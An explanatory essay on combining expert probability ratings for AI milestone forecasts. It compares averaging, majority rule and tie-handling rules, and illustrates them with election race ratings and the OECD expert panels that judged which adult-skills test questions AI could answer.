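The mean is more than twice the median because some respondents gave very distant dates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated anything beyond 5,000 years as "never". A single answer of 5,000 years among 164 would add about 30 years to the mean and barely move the median. An extreme probability has a limited effect on the mean because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. With the working values, one of four experts can move the average by at most (0.85 − 0.15) / 4 = 0.175.

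Majority rule counts only whether each expert's rating falls on the yes or no side. It treats "likely" and "leaning yes" as the same vote, so it can disagree with the average. If two experts rate a milestone "leaning yes" and a third rates it "unlikely", the majority is two to one for yes, but the average is (0.65 + 0.65 + 0.15) / 3 ≈ 0.48, just under even odds. The main advantage of majority rule is that nobody has to agree on what "likely" means in numbers.

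The next table applies averaging and majority rule to the whole panel, leaving toss-ups out of the vote.

| Milestone | Average | Yes side | No side | Majority call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.80 | 4 | 0 | yes |
| M2 | 0.66 | 3 | 0 | yes |
| M3 | 0.60 | 2 | 2 | undecided |
| M4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | undecided |
| M5 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | undecided |
| M6 | 0.25 | 0 | 4 | no |

The averages add up to an expected count of 3.31 milestones out of six. Majority rule gives two yes calls and one no call, and leaves three milestones undecided until the forecaster applies a tie rule.

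### Yes calls and expected counts

Even without ties, the number of yes calls would usually differ from the expected count. Suppose five milestones each have a probability of 0.6, so the expected count is 5 × 0.6 = 3. A forecaster who has to call each one yes or no should call all five yes, because each is more likely than not to arrive. The expected number of wrong calls is then 5 × 0.4 = 2. Calling only three yes would raise it to 3 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.4.

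If five milestones each have a 0.6 probability of arriving, yes is the best guess for each one, but five is a poor forecast of how many will arrive. The expected count is 5 × 0.6 = 3, which is the best guess about the total in the sense that it minimizes the expected squared error. The chance that all five arrive is 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08 if the milestones are independent, and at most 0.60 if they are not.

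Counting yes calls exaggerates whichever way the panel leans. Five milestones at 0.4 each, for example, produce no yes calls but an expected count of 2. For a list of ambitious milestones with near deadlines, the number of yes calls will tend to be too low. The same difference between yes calls and expected count explains The Postrider's odd projection of a win for Harris.

### Why the mapping comes before the averaging

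Averaging category numbers, from 1 for unlikely to 5 for likely, and converting only the average into a probability assumes that the categories are equally spaced. This assumption can change the forecast a good deal.

M3's ratings become 5, 5, 2 and 2, which average 3.5, halfway between toss-up and leaning yes. With the working values, that midpoint is (0.50 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.575, close to the 0.60 that comes from mapping each rating to a probability before averaging. The difference is small because the working values are almost evenly spaced.

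Cook's final hit rates are not. With 0.97 for likely, 0.94 for leaning yes, and their mirror images on the no side, the two orders give

- ranks first: (0.50 + 0.94) / 2 = 0.72
- mapping first: (0.97 + 0.97 + 0.06 + 0.06) / 4 ≈ 0.52

Under these hit rates, a "leaning no" is almost as strong as a "likely" in the opposite direction, so two of each nearly cancel out. The ranks don't reflect this because they place "leaning no" only one step below a toss-up and "likely" two steps above it. The two orders always agree only if the mapping has equal steps, such as 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90.

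### When two "likely" forecasts become "very likely"

People who combine forecasts in their heads often don't average them, particularly when the forecasts are in words. Robert Mislavsky and Celia Gaertig ran eight studies with 7,334 participants for *Combining Probability Forecasts*. Participants mostly stayed close to the advisers' percentage when two advisers gave the same one, but when both used a phrase such as "likely", participants were more inclined to "count" the forecasts, giving an estimate closer to certainty than either adviser's.

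Chicago Booth describes a study in which participants estimated how likely a stock's price was to be higher a year later, after seeing forecasts from two fictional financial advisers. They answered on a scale from 1 ("nearly impossible") to 10 ("nearly certain"). In the verbal group, both advisers said that a rise was "rather likely", which was equivalent to a 7, and more than 29% of participants answered 8, 9 or 10. In the numerical group, almost 90% did not go higher than the advisers. The effect is clear, but most people in both groups did not go higher than the advisers.

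Mislavsky and Gaertig found the same pattern when the forecasts were about real baseball games, when they arrived one after another, and when participants bet money on a football game. Dinerstein writes in *How to Combine Experts' Predictions?* that additional data suggested the effect grew with the number of advisers up to about five and then levelled off.

Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, repeated the stock experiment with 597 participants and two new phrases. On average, people put "a chance" at about 42% and "not completely certain" at about 52%. Two forecasts of "a chance" raised people's estimates, although simply moving away from the midpoint would have lowered them. Two forecasts of "not completely certain" lowered estimates. Teigen and colleagues concluded that the direction of the wording matters more than the level of probability. "A chance"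 draws attention to the event happening, and "not completely certain" to the possibility that it won't. They also found a weaker upward shift for numbers, even for two forecasts of 30–40%, so the effects of words and numbers differ less clearly than the original studies suggested.

Whether the stronger answer is correct depends on where the advisers got their information. If two experts have read the same evidence and both conclude 0.70, the second opinion confirms that the first expert read the evidence sensibly but adds no new evidence, and 0.70 is about right. If their evidence is entirely separate, the answer should usually be more extreme. Suppose that both started at 0.50 and that their evidence is independent once the outcome is given. The odds then multiply:

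(0.70 / 0.30) × (0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 5.4, which is a probability of 0.84

The combined forecast also depends on where the experts started. If both had started at 0.90 and separate bad news had lowered each forecast to 0.70, the same reasoning would give about 0.38, which is less likely than not even though both experts considered the milestone likely.

In *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, Strueder and Windschitl (2024) tested whether people notice this distinction. Participants judged the chances of randomly paired tennis doubles teams, using forecasts from two scouts. Either both scouts had watched both players, or each had watched a different player. Participants gave an estimate on a nine-point scale after each scout's forecast. In the first experiment, with 241 participants, the scouts always agreed. The table shows the average shift towards the nearer end of the scale.

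| Condition | Average shift in scale points |
|---|---|
| Scouts with the same evidence | 0.22 |
| Scouts with separate evidence | 0.38 |
| Forecasts in numbers | 0.15 |
| Forecasts in words | 0.45 |

People responded to separate evidence, as they should, but switching from numbers to words made a larger difference even though it adds no evidence. A second experiment with 238 participants, in which the scouts' forecasts differed by one step, gave similar results, though wording had a smaller effect. The experiments also made the source of the evidence unusually obvious. Strueder and Windschitl note that in earlier research people largely ignored how much their advisers' information overlapped.

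A reader who sees three likely ratings and a leaning yes for M1 may therefore conclude "very likely", although the average is 0.80. That would be right only if the four experts had a good deal of separate evidence. With entirely separate evidence and a starting point of 0.50, the multiplication would give M1 a probability of 0.997. Such separation is hard to believe of a panel on AI, whose members will have seen many of the same papers and test results. The plain average may still be too cautious. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar argue in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* that people's probability estimates often differ more because of differences in information than because of random noise. Averaging removes noise well, but it underuses information that only some of the experts have. The right adjustment depends on how much the experts' information overlaps.

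### How PollyVote pools election ratings

PollyVote, a long-running project that combines forecasts of US elections, converts expert ratings to numbers and averages them, much as in the small example. Graefe's *The PollyVote Forecast for the 2024 US Presidential Election* gives the conversion table in an endnote. The last column below, added for comparison, shows the hit rates of Cook's final ratings.

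| Rating | PollyVote's probability for the favoured party | Cook's final ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% | almost always right |
| Likely | 80% | 97% |
| Leans | 67% | 94% |
| Tilt | 55% | no such category |
| Toss-up | 50% | about even |

As PollyVote's *Expert judgment* explains, the project converts each forecaster's rating of a race and then averages the probabilities for that race across forecasters. It then runs 100,000 simulations that treat the races as independent, which is a separate and more doubtful step. If two raters call a state Leans Democratic, three call it a Toss-up and one calls it Tilt Republican, the Democrat's probability is

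(2 × 0.67 + 3 × 0.50 + 0.45) / 6 ≈ 0.55

PollyVote maps each rating to a number before combining the ratings, so it can handle both seven-category and nine-category scales. Averaging ranks would not work, because the third category from the top is "Leans" on one scale but might be something else on another.

Graefe gives no derivation for the percentages, and they look low. They imply that a party with 20 Safe states would lose two of them on average, although Safe ratings hardly ever fail. Some caution is reasonable for ratings published months before an election, but much of this error cancels out in the total only because both parties have Safe states. PollyVote also uses one table for every rater, so a Lean from Cook and a Lean from the Crystal Ball both become 67%, even though Cook's Lean ratings have been right much more often. Using a single table for a panel of AI experts would likewise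 ignore any differences in their accuracy.

PollyVote also converts each rater's list separately, as its *Cook Political Report* does for Cook. In early October 2024, the six rating sites that Graefe lists gave Kamala Harris between 272 and 280 electoral votes. She won 226, so no weighted average of the six totals could have been accurate.

### Equal weights or a track record

PollyVote gives its raters equal weights, and Graefe defends this mainly on the grounds that past accuracy is often a poor guide to future accuracy. People who try to pick the best forecast, for example by trusting whichever one did best last time, are often wrong, and averaging keeps them from relying entirely on a bad choice. Across the five presidential elections from 2004 to 2020, PollyVote's combined forecast missed the popular vote by an average of 0.8 percentage points over the last 100 days, less than any of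 its components. That forecast combined vote shares from polls, models and other methods, so its record supports averaging in general more than averaging ratings in particular. Strueder and Windschitl cite broader evidence that simple averages often do as well as weighted ones, and that three to six advisers can be enough to reduce random error significantly.

Equal weights can be given to individual experts or to groups of experts. PollyVote averages within each type of method before it averages across types, so its eight poll averages together get the same weight as its two naive forecasts. A panel could likewise average within each employer or research group first. If A and B were colleagues and C and D each worked somewhere different, M3 would be (0.85 + 0.35 + 0.35) / 3 ≈ 0.52, compared with 0.60 when every expert counts equally.

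The argument for weighting experts by their track records is that some are better than others, and equal weights give the better ones too little influence. Suppose two experts' probabilities have independent errors, and their typical errors (standard deviations) are 0.10 and 0.20. The ideal weights are proportional to 1 / error², which gives 80% to the better expert and 20% to the other.

| Weights for the better and the worse expert | Typical error of the pooled forecast |
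|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.09 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.10 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.11 |
| 20% and 80%, by mistake | 0.16 |

Equal weights do worse here than relying on the better expert alone. But picking the wrong expert adds more error than picking the right one removes. The 80/20 weights have a lower squared error than equal weights only if the forecaster identifies the better expert more than three times in four.

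It is difficult to tell which expert is better from a short track record. Suppose one expert calls 80% of milestones correctly and another 70%, and their successes are independent. After ten milestones, the better expert is ahead only about 60% of the time, the two are tied about 18% of the time, and the worse expert is ahead about 22% of the time. Even after 40 milestones, the better expert is ahead only about four times in five. Few AI experts have made that many forecasts with known outcomes, and it will take years to learn the outcomes of forecasts about distant milestones.

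An expert with a poor record may need a separate mapping from ratings to probabilities instead of a lower weight. *Probability Forecasts and Their Combination* names miscalibration as one of the main challenges for combined forecasts, and lower weights don't correct it. If an expert's "likely" milestones arrive 60% of the time and their "unlikely" ones 10% of the time, the expert is still good at telling milestones apart. Converting that expert's "likely" to 0.60 and "unlikely" to 0.10 uses the information better than ignoring half of it. Estimating a separate mapping also requires data.

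Equal weights are the sensible default for a new panel. Any departure from them should be stated in advance so that nobody can choose weights to get the answer they want. Moderate departures often have little effect on the result. In the small example, even doubling the weight of A, the most optimistic of the four experts, only raises the expected count from 3.31 to (2 × 4.05 + 3.70 + 3.00 + 2.50) / 5 = 3.46.

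## What to do with toss-ups and split votes

In the small example, majority rule gave a yes for M1 and M2, a no for M6, and no decision for M3, M4 and M5. With half the milestones undecided, the tie rule has more influence on the total than any single expert. The table compares eight tie rules applied to the same ratings.

| Tie rule | Milestones reached | Assumption about the undecided milestones |
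|---|---|---|
| Count half | 3.5 of 6 | Half of them arrive |
| Leave out | 2 of 3, or 67% | They would divide in the same way as the others |
| Count as no | 2 of 6 | None of them arrive |
| Count as yes | 5 of 6 | All of them arrive |
| Flip a coin | 2 to 5, on average 3.5 | Half of them arrive, and chance may decide which |
| Use a base rate, here 20% | 2.6 of 6 | They resemble some set of past cases |
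| Make the experts lean | 2 to 4, with M3 still tied | Experts who answered "toss-up" have a useful hunch |
| Ask one more expert | 2 to 5 | The extra expert has something to add |

### The simpler rules

Counting half is a decent default when a forecaster knows nothing else about the undecided milestones, because it favours neither side. It suits M4, which all four experts rated a toss-up, if they meant that the chances were even. It suits M3 less well because it ignores the yes side's greater confidence, which gives M3 an average of 0.60.

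Leaving ties out gives a share of 67%, while counting each tie as half gives 3.5 / 6 ≈ 58%. Applying the 67% to the whole list means forecasting four milestones out of six. That is hard to justify, because experts tend to agree on the easy cases, so the milestones without ties are not a fair sample of the list. A forecaster who does leave ties out should at least report the result as "two of the three milestones on which the panel took a side".

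A forecaster can also leave out individual toss-ups before pooling. For M2 that removes D's rating and raises the average from 0.66 to (0.85 + 0.65 + 0.65) / 3 ≈ 0.72. The effect is larger when most of the panel is undecided. *12 House Races That Forecasters See Going Different Ways* (Arrieta-Kenna, 2026) compares ten forecasters' ratings of the 435 US House races. In Kentucky's 6th district, two forecasters leaned Republican, one leaned Democratic and seven called the race a toss-up. Without the toss-ups, the panel favours the Republican two to one. The Democrat won, according to a Decision Desk HQ projection quoted in Townhall's *Cooked* (2026). One race can't show that the rule is bad, but "two to one" described the panel poorly because most of its forecasters were undecided.

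Counting ties as no treats the status quo as the default. This is somewhat reasonable for AI milestones, since a milestone fails unless someone builds the system and demonstrates it in time. But forecasting that every tied milestone will fail is a strong claim. If M3, M4 and M5 each had an even chance and were independent, the probability that none of them is met would be 0.5³ ≈ 0.13.

Sometimes the event has its own tie rule, so the forecaster doesn't have to assume one. The US Senate has 100 seats, and the vice president breaks tied votes. Akashic's *Forecast methodology*, which describes an election forecast for 2026, therefore counts a 50–50 Senate as Republican control. A milestone can have a similar rule, such as one that counts a disputed test result as a failure. The forecaster then knows how to score a disputed result but still has to work out how to forecast one.

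Counting ties as yes for dangerous capabilities mixes up the forecast with the decision about whether to prepare. Being unprepared could be much worse than preparing for nothing, but the decision can account for that while the forecast stays at 0.50. Suppose preparing uses 1 unit of resources and being caught unprepared loses 4. Preparing is then worthwhile whenever the probability is above 1 / 4 = 0.25, so a milestone at 0.50 justifies preparing without being counted as a yes.

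Flipping a coin for each tie gives the same average total as counting it as half, but it adds noise. With three ties, the total has a one-in-eight chance of being 2 and the same chance of being 5, so two forecasters with identical ratings could publish very different results. If the chances really are even, recording the coin flip as a certain yes or no also gives an expected Brier score of 0.50, which is twice as bad as the 0.25 from stating a probability of 0.50. Coin flips are mainly useful in theory, as a neutral comparison for other rules.

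### "More than 50%" or "at least 50%"

Suppose a forecaster gives each toss-up half a vote and counts a milestone as reached if its share of yes votes is high enough. The wording of that threshold will usually determine how ties are handled, even if the forecaster never thought about them.

| Milestone | Yes votes out of 4 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 4 | 100% |
| M2 | 3.5 | 88% |
| M3 | 2 | 50% |
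| M4 | 2 | 50% |
| M5 | 2 | 50% |
| M6 | 0 | 0% |

The count is two if the threshold is "more than 50%" and five if it is "at least 50%". The difference in a spreadsheet is one character, and readers of the finished report would probably never notice it.

Applying the threshold to average probabilities helps a little. M3 then has 0.60 and passes, but M4 and M5 are still exactly on the threshold, so the count is three or five, depending on whether meeting the threshold counts as passing.

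A complete method needs a rule for toss-ups and a rule for split votes, because settling the first doesn't necessarily settle the second. If every toss-up counts as a no vote, M4 loses 0–4 and M5 loses 1–3. If every toss-up counts as a yes vote, both pass. M3 is tied 2–2 either way because nobody rated it a toss-up.

### Why a fourth vote adds nothing

Suppose that experts vote yes or no, that each is right 70% of the time whether or not the milestone arrives, and that their errors are independent. A majority of three experts is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

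0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

With four experts, a clear majority is right with probability

0.7⁴ + 4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 = 0.240 + 0.412 ≈ 0.652

and the vote is tied 2–2 with probability

6 × 0.7² × 0.3² ≈ 0.265

If a coin flip settles each tie, half the ties come out right, and the accuracy of four experts is 0.652 + 0.265 / 2 ≈ 0.784, exactly the same as that of three.

This happens because the fourth vote can only matter when the first three split 2–1 and the fourth expert joins the minority. The probability is 0.441 × 0.3 ≈ 0.132 that two of the three are right and the fourth is wrong, and 0.189 × 0.7 ≈ 0.132 that two are wrong and the fourth is right. In both cases the coin reverses the three-expert result half the time, so the gains and losses cancel. The same is true for any accuracy and for any step from an odd panel to the next even one.

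A fixed tie rule changes where the errors fall. The last column of the table below assumes a list of 100 milestones, 50 of which arrive.

| How four experts settle ties | Right if the milestone arrives | Right if it does not | Yes calls out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 78.4% | 78.4% | 50 |
| Ties count as no | 65.2% | 91.6% | 37 |
| Ties count as yes | 91.6% | 65.2% | 63 |

All three versions are right 78.4% of the time on this list. But changing the tie rule alone moves the number of yes calls from 37 to 63, with no bias among the experts in either direction. Someone who compared a panel that counted ties as no with one that counted them as yes could easily conclude that the second panel was more optimistic about AI.

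The bias can be useful if the forecaster knows which outcome is more common. If only 20% of the milestones on a list are reached, counting ties as no is right 0.2 × 65.2% + 0.8 × 91.6% ≈ 86.3% of the time, compared with 78.4% when a coin flip decides ties. If 80% are reached, the same rule is right only 70.5% of the time.

### What a tie says about the odds

The voting model also gives an argument for using a base rate. A 2–2 tie is equally likely, at 26.5%, whether or not the milestone arrives, so a tied vote is no evidence either way. If b is the share of comparable milestones that arrive, then

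P(arrives | tie) = (b × 0.265) / (b × 0.265 + (1 − b) × 0.265) = b

The probability of a tied milestone is therefore the base rate, so counting a tie as 0.50 is correct only if half of such milestones arrive.

The result depends on the experts being as good at recognising milestones that will arrive as those that won't. Suppose they vote yes on 80% of the milestones that arrive but also on 40% of those that don't. A 2–2 tie then has a probability of 6 × 0.8² × 0.2² ≈ 0.154 if the milestone arrives and 6 × 0.4² × 0.6² ≈ 0.346 if it doesn't. With a base rate of 0.50, the probability that a tied milestone arrives is 0.154 / (0.154 + 0.346) ≈ 0.31. It is below the base rate because these experts vote yes too easily, so their two no votes are stronger evidence than their two yes votes.

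Election toss-ups have shown a similar lean. Morris (2026), in *The race raters are lowballing the Democrats*, examined Cook's House ratings from 45 days before the 2010, 2014, 2018 and 2022 midterms. Voters often use these elections, held halfway through a president's term, to punish the president's party.

| Cook's rating | Seats | Won by the president's party |
|---|---|---|
| Leans to the president's party | 86 | 78% |
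| Toss-up | 131 | 33% |
| Leans to the other party | 37 | 5% |

The president's party won only a third of the toss-ups, and the Lean ratings also overestimated it. They were right 95% of the time when they favoured the opposition but only 78% when they favoured the president's party. Morris found the same two-to-one split in the toss-ups of Inside Elections and the Crystal Ball.

When Morris wrote in September 2026, Cook rated 206 House seats as at least leaning Democratic, 208 as at least leaning Republican and 21 as toss-ups. A majority requires 218. If every other seat is counted as certain, the rule for handling toss-ups determines which party is forecast to win the House.

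| Rule for the 21 toss-ups | Democratic seats |
|---|---|
| Republicans win them all | 206 |
| Democrats win 44% | 215 |
| Count half | 216.5 |
| Democrats win 67% | 220 |
| Democrats win them all | 227 |

Both the 44% and the 67% are real base rates for Cook's House toss-ups. The 67% is Morris's figure for the party out of power in midterms. The 44% comes from Latest Poll Results' *Analyst-Based Odds*, which covers the five elections from 2012 to 2020 and groups results by party, regardless of who was president. A forecaster who wanted a particular answer could find a base rate to support it. Morris's comparison was more relevant because 2026 was a midterm with a Republican president, but it used only four elections, and the 131 races in them were far from independent.

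Morris also replaced the usual values for every category, not only toss-ups, with historical rates. Averaged over the three raters, this raised the Democrats' implied total from 218 to 228 seats. Democrats won or were projected to win 255 to 260 (Morris 2026, *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*), so the correction went in the right direction but removed only about a quarter of the error. Morris runs FiftyPlusOne, a forecasting model that competes with the raters he criticised, although the hit rates are easy enough to check.

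No tie rule would have corrected the raters' forecasts that year. Cook's final ratings favoured Democrats in 222 seats and had 18 toss-ups, according to The Big Picture's *What I'm Watching for As the First Returns Come In* (2026), so counting every toss-up as a Democratic win still gives only 240. In *The Democratic Wins No Election Forecaster Expected*, Jeyaretnam (2026) counted more than a dozen House seats that Democrats won even though all ten forecasters had rated them either toss-up or favouring Republicans.

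AI milestones have no comparable set of past toss-ups. A forecaster can still use a rough base rate, such as the share of similar milestones that met their deadlines, but has to choose the comparison group before seeing how it affects the total.

### One more expert

A fifth expert breaks a 2–2 tie, provided that expert takes a side. If experts are independent and each is right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for three or four.

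The forecaster doesn't need the fifth expert's opinion on the whole list. A fifth vote can change the result only when the first four are tied, so asking about the tied milestones alone gives the same accuracy:

0.652 + 0.265 × 0.7 ≈ 0.837

On average that is about one milestone in four. In practice the gain is likely to be smaller, since the experts' information overlaps.

This rule gives one person a lot of power. In the small example, a fifth expert, E, would settle M3, M4 and M5 alone and could put the total anywhere from two to five. If the organiser chooses E after seeing the ties, the organiser's views can influence the result, even unintentionally. The panel should therefore name its tiebreaker before anyone votes. It also needs a fallback in case E answers "toss-up", which is quite likely for a milestone such as M4 that four colleagues found too close to call.

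### Ties in a forecast date

Tie rules have a different effect when the forecast is a date. Suppose a panel rates one capability against four deadlines, and the pooled ratings give 0.35 for the end of 2027, toss-ups for 2028 and 2029, and 0.65 for 2030. The forecaster wants the date at which the probability reaches 50%.

If a toss-up counts as 0.55, the probability passes 50% between the first two deadlines:

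2027 + (0.50 − 0.35) / (0.55 − 0.35) = 2027.75

If it counts as 0.45, the crossing comes between the last two:

2029 + (0.50 − 0.45) / (0.65 − 0.45) = 2029.25

Because each year number refers to the end of that year, these dates are about the end of September 2028 and the end of March 2030. Changing the value of one category by ten percentage points has moved the forecast by a year and a half. If the value is exactly 0.50, the curve is flat from the end of 2028 to the end of 2029, and every date in that range fits equally well.

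| Rule | Date of 50% probability |
|---|---|
| Toss-up counts as 0.55 | 2027.75 |
| First deadline with at least 50%, toss-up as 0.50 | 2028 |
| Leave the toss-ups out and interpolate | 2028.5 |
| Toss-up counts as exactly 0.50 | anywhere from 2028 to 2029 |
| Toss-up counts as 0.45 | 2029.25 |
| First deadline with more than 50%, toss-up as 0.50 | 2030 |

Assigning a base rate to toss-ups can make forecasts inconsistent. With a value of 0.33, for example, the probability that a capability has arrived falls from 0.35 by the end of 2027 to 0.33 by the end of 2028. It cannot fall, because a capability that arrives by 2027 has also arrived by 2028.

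Giving both toss-ups the same value is slightly odd too, because it implies the capability has no chance of arriving during 2029. The panel more likely believes something like 0.47 for 2028 and 0.53 for 2029, which a five-step scale can't record. Those values put the date at 2028.5, the same as leaving the toss-ups out. I would use that as the central date in a case like this and print the range from the end of 2028 to the end of 2029 next to it. A forecaster who needs more precision has to ask the experts for percentages at the two middle deadlines.

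### Making experts lean

Some forecasters don't allow toss-ups. Akashic Edge, which rates US elections, calls the category "often a cop-out" that protects forecasters from being wrong. Its scale has four steps for each party, and its conversion table gives the weakest, "tilt", a 58% chance of winning. The complaint has some merit, because an expert who answers "toss-up" may have a hunch worth recording, and the category makes it easy not to report it.

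Whether forced leans improve a forecast depends on how often they are right and on the number the forecaster gives them. Suppose that experts who have to choose a side are right 60% of the time. Stating a probability of 0.60 for the side they choose has an expected Brier score of

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24

| How the forecaster records the lean | Expected Brier score |
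|---|---|
| 0.50, ignoring the lean | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 0.65, the working value for "leaning yes" | 0.24 |
| 0.94, the hit rate of Cook's final Lean ratings | 0.36 |
| A flat yes or no | 0.40 |

Recording the lean honestly improves the score by 0.01, while recording it as a certainty worsens the score by 0.15. In general, a lean recorded at probability q beats 0.50 only if its hit rate is above (q + 0.5) / 2. A value of 0.65 requires a hit rate above 57.5%. A flat yes requires one above 75%, and experts who are right that often should not have called the milestones toss-ups.

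Forced leans need their own category and value, because including them with voluntary leans makes the shared category less reliable. The Crystal Ball moves its toss-ups into Lean at the end of a campaign, while Cook keeps them separate. The hit rates that Latest Poll Results gives for House ratings from 2012 to 2020 are consistent with this loss of reliability.

| House rating | Cook | Crystal Ball | Inside Elections |
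|---|---|---|---|
| Lean Democratic | 87.3% | 67.7% | 80.0% |
| Lean Republican | 93.7% | 84.4% | 87.5% |
| Tilt Democratic | none | none | 66.7% |
| Tilt Republican | none | none | 81.6% |

The Crystal Ball's Lean ratings were the least accurate of the three in both directions, as Latest Poll Results predicted. Both Tilt ratings did better than a coin flip, which is encouraging for forcing raters to lean. But Inside Elections also has a toss-up category, so its analysts tilted those races by choice.

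The easiest way to get the benefit is to ask each expert who answers "toss-up" a second question, "If you had to choose, which side?", and record both answers. The panel can later check whether the second answers were better than chance, but it will need about 100 resolved milestones to clearly distinguish a true hit rate of 60% from 50%.

Forced leaning also doesn't always break ties. M3 stays tied, and if the four experts on M4 each choose a side at random, the new vote is tied again with probability 6 / 16 = 37.5%.

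Forecasters can also force a lean on a pooled result. Election Tracker Live's *Our final calls for the 2026 midterms* (2026) averages ratings, polls and market prices with a formula, which leaned very slightly Republican in the Senate races in Kansas and Iowa. The editors called both races for the Democrats, who won them. The site labelled the two calls as editorial and printed the formula's result beside them, which is good practice. The successes are weak evidence of skill, though, because almost any call for the Democrats in a close race would have been right. CBS News' *Where Democrats won big in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the party had won 10 of the 11 Senate battlegrounds, with the last still undecided.

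### The Crystal Ball's final calls

Sabato's Crystal Ball has practised forced leaning for years. It uses toss-ups during the campaign, then moves nearly all of them to one side just before election day. Its *Our Final 2024 Ratings* (2024) describes this as laying cards on the table and reminds readers that "leans" does not mean "safe". In 2020 it made an exception for both Georgia Senate races, leaving them as toss-ups because its analysts expected run-offs, and both races went to run-offs.

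These calls have a mixed record. Sabato's Crystal Ball (2020) logged its rating changes for that year, and 270toWin's *Crystal Ball 2024 Electoral College Ratings* (2024) lists the Crystal Ball's final presidential calls. The last column of the table compares those calls with the election results.

| Toss-ups moved in the final ratings | To Democrats | To Republicans | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| President 2020 (five states and one Maine district) | 2 | 4 | 5 of 6 |
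| House 2020 | 11 | 7 | 7 of 18 |
| Senate and governor 2020 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| President 2024 | 4 | 3 | 3 of 7 |
| Total | 18 | 15 | 16 of 33 |

Getting 16 of 33 leans right is no better than coin flipping. A forecaster who had recorded each lean at 0.60 would have a Brier score of 0.26 on these races, slightly worse than the 0.25 for ignoring the leans and recording 0.50 every time. Treating each lean as certain would have scored 0.52.

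However, Republicans won 32 of the 33 races, so all 15 calls for them were right and 17 of the 18 calls for Democrats were wrong. When toss-ups fall one way like this, 33 calls contain far less information about the analysts' skill than 33 unrelated ones would. Split Ticket found that in races Cook still rated Toss Up, the Crystal Ball's picks were right 78% of the time in 2018 and 50% in 2022. These results don't rule out a long-run hit rate of 60%, but I wouldn't assume that rate for a new panel on AI without evidence from that panel.

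The 2024 House elections show how assigning every toss-up to a party affects the total. Shortly before its final ratings, the Crystal Ball had 209 seats at least leaning Democratic, 212 at least leaning Republican and 14 toss-ups, according to its archive page *2024 Senate*. It then moved eight toss-ups to the Democrats and six to the Republicans, and switched one Iowa seat from Republican to Democratic. The result was a Democratic majority of 218 to 217, which its editors told readers they were predicting "with little confidence", as quoted by The Hill. Republicans won the House 220 to 215, so the forecast had the wrong winner but was off by only three seats. Counting each toss-up as half a seat for each party would have given the Democrats 209 + 7 = 216 seats, one more than they won and short of the 218 needed for a majority.

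## The OECD panels that rated AI on reading and number tests

The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) tests how well people aged 16 to 65 read and handle numbers. In 2016, and again in 2021, the OECD asked computer scientists which of the test's questions AI could answer. Most of their ratings concern AI at the time rather than a future milestone, but the OECD still needed rules for counting votes and handling undecided experts to produce a total. It published enough detail to work out how much the total depends on those rules.

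### How the experts rated the questions

In 2016, 11 computer scientists went through the test in a two-day workshop and answered Yes, Maybe or No for each question, according to the OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021*. The 2021 panel also had 11 members, six of them from the first panel.

The OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* describes the second round. The experts had two weeks to rate 57 literacy questions and 56 numeracy questions in an online survey. The literacy questions involve finding and interpreting information in texts such as job postings, e-mails and newspaper articles. The numeracy questions involve things like budgets, percentages, graphs and maps. Each question has a difficulty level, from below Level 1 to Level 5, based on how many adults get it right.

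The experts rated their confidence that AI could answer each question in steps of 25 percentage points, from 0% for a definite no to 100% for a definite yes, with 50% labelled "Maybe". A rating of 25% therefore means that the expert thinks AI probably can't answer the question. This is close to the five-step scale for milestones, with "Maybe" as the toss-up, but experts with no opinion could also answer "Don't know", an option the milestone scale lacks.

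The instructions also defined what counted as AI. Experts had to consider techniques already in the literature and imagine a research team with one year and USD 1 million to adapt them to the test. They were to imagine one system for all the literacy questions and another for all the numeracy questions.

Ten days after the survey, the panel met online for four hours. Each expert had received their own ratings next to the group averages, and the discussion focused on the questions with the most disagreement. This follows the Delphi method, in which experts rate independently, see how the group answered and then rate again, usually in the hope that their views will converge. None of the 11 experts revised their ratings after the meeting, although all of them could.

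The experts disagreed so much on numeracy that the OECD added four specialists in mathematical reasoning by AI, who rated the numeracy questions in September 2022. The numeracy results therefore come from 15 people and the literacy results from 11.

### Three ways to count the same answers

The 2016 study averaged the experts' ratings. For the later study, the OECD switched to majority rule, which counts a question as solvable by AI if more than half of the votes are yes. AI's score is the share of questions counted as solvable, excluding those on which neither side reached a majority. The OECD's *Experts' assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* calculates this score in three ways.

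- The yes/no rule treats 75% and 100% as yes votes and 0% and 25% as no votes. It ignores Maybe.
- The weighted rule also ignores Maybe, but gives less weight to hesitant answers. A 75% rating is 0.75 of a yes vote, and a 25% rating is 0.75 of a no vote.
- The half-yes rule uses the same weights and adds each Maybe as half a yes vote.

The weighted rule makes a majority harder to reach. Suppose 15 experts give valid answers: five answer 100%, three 75% and seven 0%. Under the yes/no rule, the vote is 8 to 7 and the question counts as solvable. Under the weighted rule, the yes side has 5 + 3 × 0.75 = 7.25 votes out of 15, or 48%, and the no side has 47%, so neither has more than half. This calculation assumes that the threshold stays at half of the valid answers even though some answers count as less than a full vote. The published counts suggest this, since weights alone would seldom produce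 an exact tie.

Counting each Maybe as half a yes vote favours AI. The OECD adopted this rule because some experts seem to have used Maybe to mean an unsure yes. If Maybe meant even chances, a neutral rule would also add half a no vote.

The overall results appear in the OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education*.

| Rule | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 80% | 66% |
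| Weighted | 81% | 67% |
| Half-yes | 83% | 73% |

For comparison, adults with average skills answer 50% of the literacy questions and 57% of the numeracy questions. Adults at proficiency Level 3 answer 67% and 74%.

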